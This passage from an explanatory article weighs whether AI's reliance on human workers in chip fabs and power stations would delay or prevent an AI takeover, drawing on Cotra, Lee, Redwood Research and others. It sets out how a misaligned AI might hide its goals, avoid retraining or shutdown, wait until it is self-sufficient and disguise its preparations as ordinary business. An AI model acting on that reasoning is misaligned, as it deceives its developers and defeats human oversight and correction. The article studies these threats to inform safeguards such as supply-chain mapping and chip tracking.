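| Can AI pick up fab workers' unwritten knowledge? | Yes, through training on the job or trial and error | Perhaps, but it could take decades |
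| Could radically new technology replace robots? | Possibly soon, if AI becomes superintelligent | Probably in the end, perhaps after decades |

Cotra also expects companies to adopt the technology quickly. In Planned Obsolescence she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the systems were good enough. Lee expects longer delays, based on his experience with delivery robots and driverless taxis.

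The events of 2026 don't settle the disagreement, because robot makers still publish little about what repairs their robots need or how long they last. Denain and Rivière warn that the recent growth in humanoid production is probably unusual, but they call it "not zero evidence" because it is faster than the growth of many products at a similar stage. Manufacturers have also invested little so far in automated production lines.

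Cotra has made some short-term forecasts that are easier to check. In January she gave a 2.5% chance that self-sufficient AI would exist by the end of 2026, and a 0.5% chance that people would irrecoverably lose control of some AI systems. In Planned Obsolescence, she explains that the second outcome means systems that could resist even a determined effort by the US military. The first figure is presumably higher because AI systems might be able to survive without people and still obey them. Neither outcome had happened by early December.

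In August she reviewed ten of her predictions about what AI could do. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) finds that AI was reaching such milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had expected. Progress in mathematics was far ahead, but no AI had come close to organising a wedding for 100 guests. She decided not to raise her odds of the extreme outcomes automatically, partly because she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI. Running a supply chain is more like planning a wedding than solving a mathematics problem, so the slower progress in logistics supports her caution.

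### How many people AI still needs

AI is self-sufficient only when it needs no people, but it might be able to take over well before then. Cotra therefore wants researchers to measure how many people it takes to keep current AI systems running, and to track the number over time. Her guess for today is tens of millions. She says the difference between a million people and a thousand matters because an AI could coerce a few hundred or a few thousand workers, or they could join it willingly.

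When Cotra suggested that millions of robots might need only thousands of human helpers, Lee disagreed, because the remaining jobs would be so scattered.

The total also leaves out where the people are and what they know. An AI could control a thousand technicians far more easily on one site than spread across a thousand mines. It could replace a worker who only follows instructions through an earpiece, but it might have no substitute for an engineer who knows why a particular machine keeps failing.

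Even if AI needed many human workers, its dependence on them would protect only some people. Fifty million workers, for example, would be about 0.6% of humanity. Providing them with food, housing and medical care would require more people, but probably not all 8 billion.

Arcade Rhetoric cites a scenario by the AI researcher Josh Clymer in which a biological weapon kills all but 3% of people and leaves the survivors powerless. About 250 million people would survive, several times as many as Cotra thinks AI needs. But if survival were random, only about 2,400 of TSMC's 80,000 employees would survive. To keep the fabs running, the AI would have to protect particular workers in advance, which might make people suspicious.

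### Why being needed doesn't make people safe

Rulers have always depended on the people they ruled. The German occupation of the Netherlands ran on Dutch labour, and in September 1944 the Dutch government in exile asked railway workers to strike. About 30,000 did, and the strike lasted until the liberation in May 1945. The Germans brought in their own staff to run military trains and blocked food shipments in retaliation. Around 20,000 people died in the famine that winter. The railway workers had leverage, but the Germans could replace them for the most urgent work, and the Dutch suffered most.

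People refusing to work for an AI would face similar difficulties. They could shut down the power stations, but those also supply hospitals and water pumps. They would also have to know that an AI was in charge. The Dutch workers knew who the occupiers were and had a government to tell them when to act. If an AI ruled through politicians and company managers, most people might think they were still working for their usual employer.

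*One does not simply replace the humans* argues that a rational AI would prefer partnership to conflict. People are very good at acting in the physical world, and replacing them would require control of everything from mining to final assembly. Other AIs would appear in the meantime, and some of them might defend people.

A reader replied that humans could spend that time disempowered and die later. Another pointed out that a hostile AI would cooperate as readily as a friendly one, and would check at each step whether it was self-sufficient enough to stop cooperating. If it offered blueprints for machines to settle Mars, its past help wouldn't show that the machines were safe to build. Competition among several hostile AIs wouldn't solve this either, because each would have the same reason to wait.

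Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares don't expect people to stay useful for long. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that people helping a superintelligence build a power station would only slow it down, as they already do with a chess computer. Cotra would call this stage supremacy. But chess takes place entirely inside a computer, and building a power station still takes thousands of workers, so the comparison shows where automation might end up but not how soon.

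An AI could also spare people it didn't need. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* offers a rough guess that if misaligned AIs (ones working against their developers' intentions) took over, about half of the people now alive would die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. It argues that keeping humans alive would delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a year, and probably by less than a month, so even a slight preference for human survival might be enough for the AIs to spare them. One commenter put the chance that AIs would care even that much at no more than 10 to 15%.

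Redwood Research puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15%. If that doesn't happen, it gives a 5% chance that the takeover itself, or the effort to hold on to power, kills everyone. It also suggests the AIs might kill fewer people to keep human allies during a transition. Dependence would protect people most during that transition. By the time industry was expanding on a scale that could cause extinction, robots would be doing the work and people would have lost that protection.

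### What an AI risks by waiting

An AI that needs people now could behave well until it no longer needs them. Meanwhile, companies would automate mines, chip fabs and power stations for profit, and the AI would have to do little except avoid suspicion. Arcade Rhetoric lists other ways to wait, such as making deals with people or pursuing its goals secretly on a small scale, all of which leave the AI free to attack later.

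But waiting is dangerous for the AI too. Its developer might retrain it, replace it with a newer model or discover its goals. If the chance of this is the same every year, then:

chance of lasting = (1 − annual chance of discovery or correction)^years

| Annual chance of discovery or correction | Still in place after 10 years | Still in place after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 61% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% |
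| 20% | 11% | 0.001% |

The annual rates are invented, but they show how much the forecasts matter. At 5% a year, a hostile AI would probably survive until Cotra's date for self-sufficiency but almost certainly not until Lee's. If Lee is right, dependence on people could prevent some takeovers as well as delay them.

The formula is too optimistic in some ways. An AI that has hidden its goals for five years may be better than average at hiding them, so its annual risk of being caught could fall. Developers also keep releasing new models, and each could have the same fault. An AI might also pass on its goals to its successors, in which case replacing it would achieve nothing.

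An AI that thought it was running out of time might attack before it was ready, while it still depended on people, and so be more likely to fail. Arcade Rhetoric gives the example of an attack that kills 100 million people and leaves clear evidence that an AI was responsible. Governments would probably shut that AI down, hunt for every copy and watch its successors much more closely. In that case, dependence on people would have prevented a takeover, but the attack would still have been an enormous disaster.

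### Preparations that look like ordinary business

People would probably notice an AI that built a secret factory to practise making chips. But if TSMC used AI to run its fabs, the AI would be practising as part of its job, and investors would welcome the results. Robots might replace maintenance crews at power stations in the same way. People would see this happening, but they couldn't tell from this whether the AI was preparing to do without them or doing what its owner wanted.

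To measure how dependent AI still is on people, Cotra suggested that someone map the whole supply chain, starting with how much of the physical work at TSMC and in power generation machines already do. The map would show how many people could stop working without affecting the AI systems. Governments could use it to estimate how long they could rely on people's labour as a safeguard, though it would not reveal the systems' intentions. Cotra warned in Planned Obsolescence against waiting until AI is obviously self-sufficient to introduce measures to align and control it, since a takeover could come first.

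Some preparations, such as hiding a store of chips or an AI trying to gain control of machines outside its job, would have no good commercial explanation. Cotra recommends watching for such steps even with current models, because an AI that tried to take over now would have to make itself less dependent on people.

Governments could also try to prolong the dependence. Arcade Rhetoric proposes keeping human workers in the AI supply chain and connecting data centres to national grids instead of giving them separate power supplies. It also recommends tracking chips so that nobody can assemble a large unmonitored cluster. An AI would then be less sure it could survive an attack on humanity. But a chipmaker that kept unnecessary workers would have higher costs than its competitors, and everyone would share the benefit, so few companies would do this unless governments required it.
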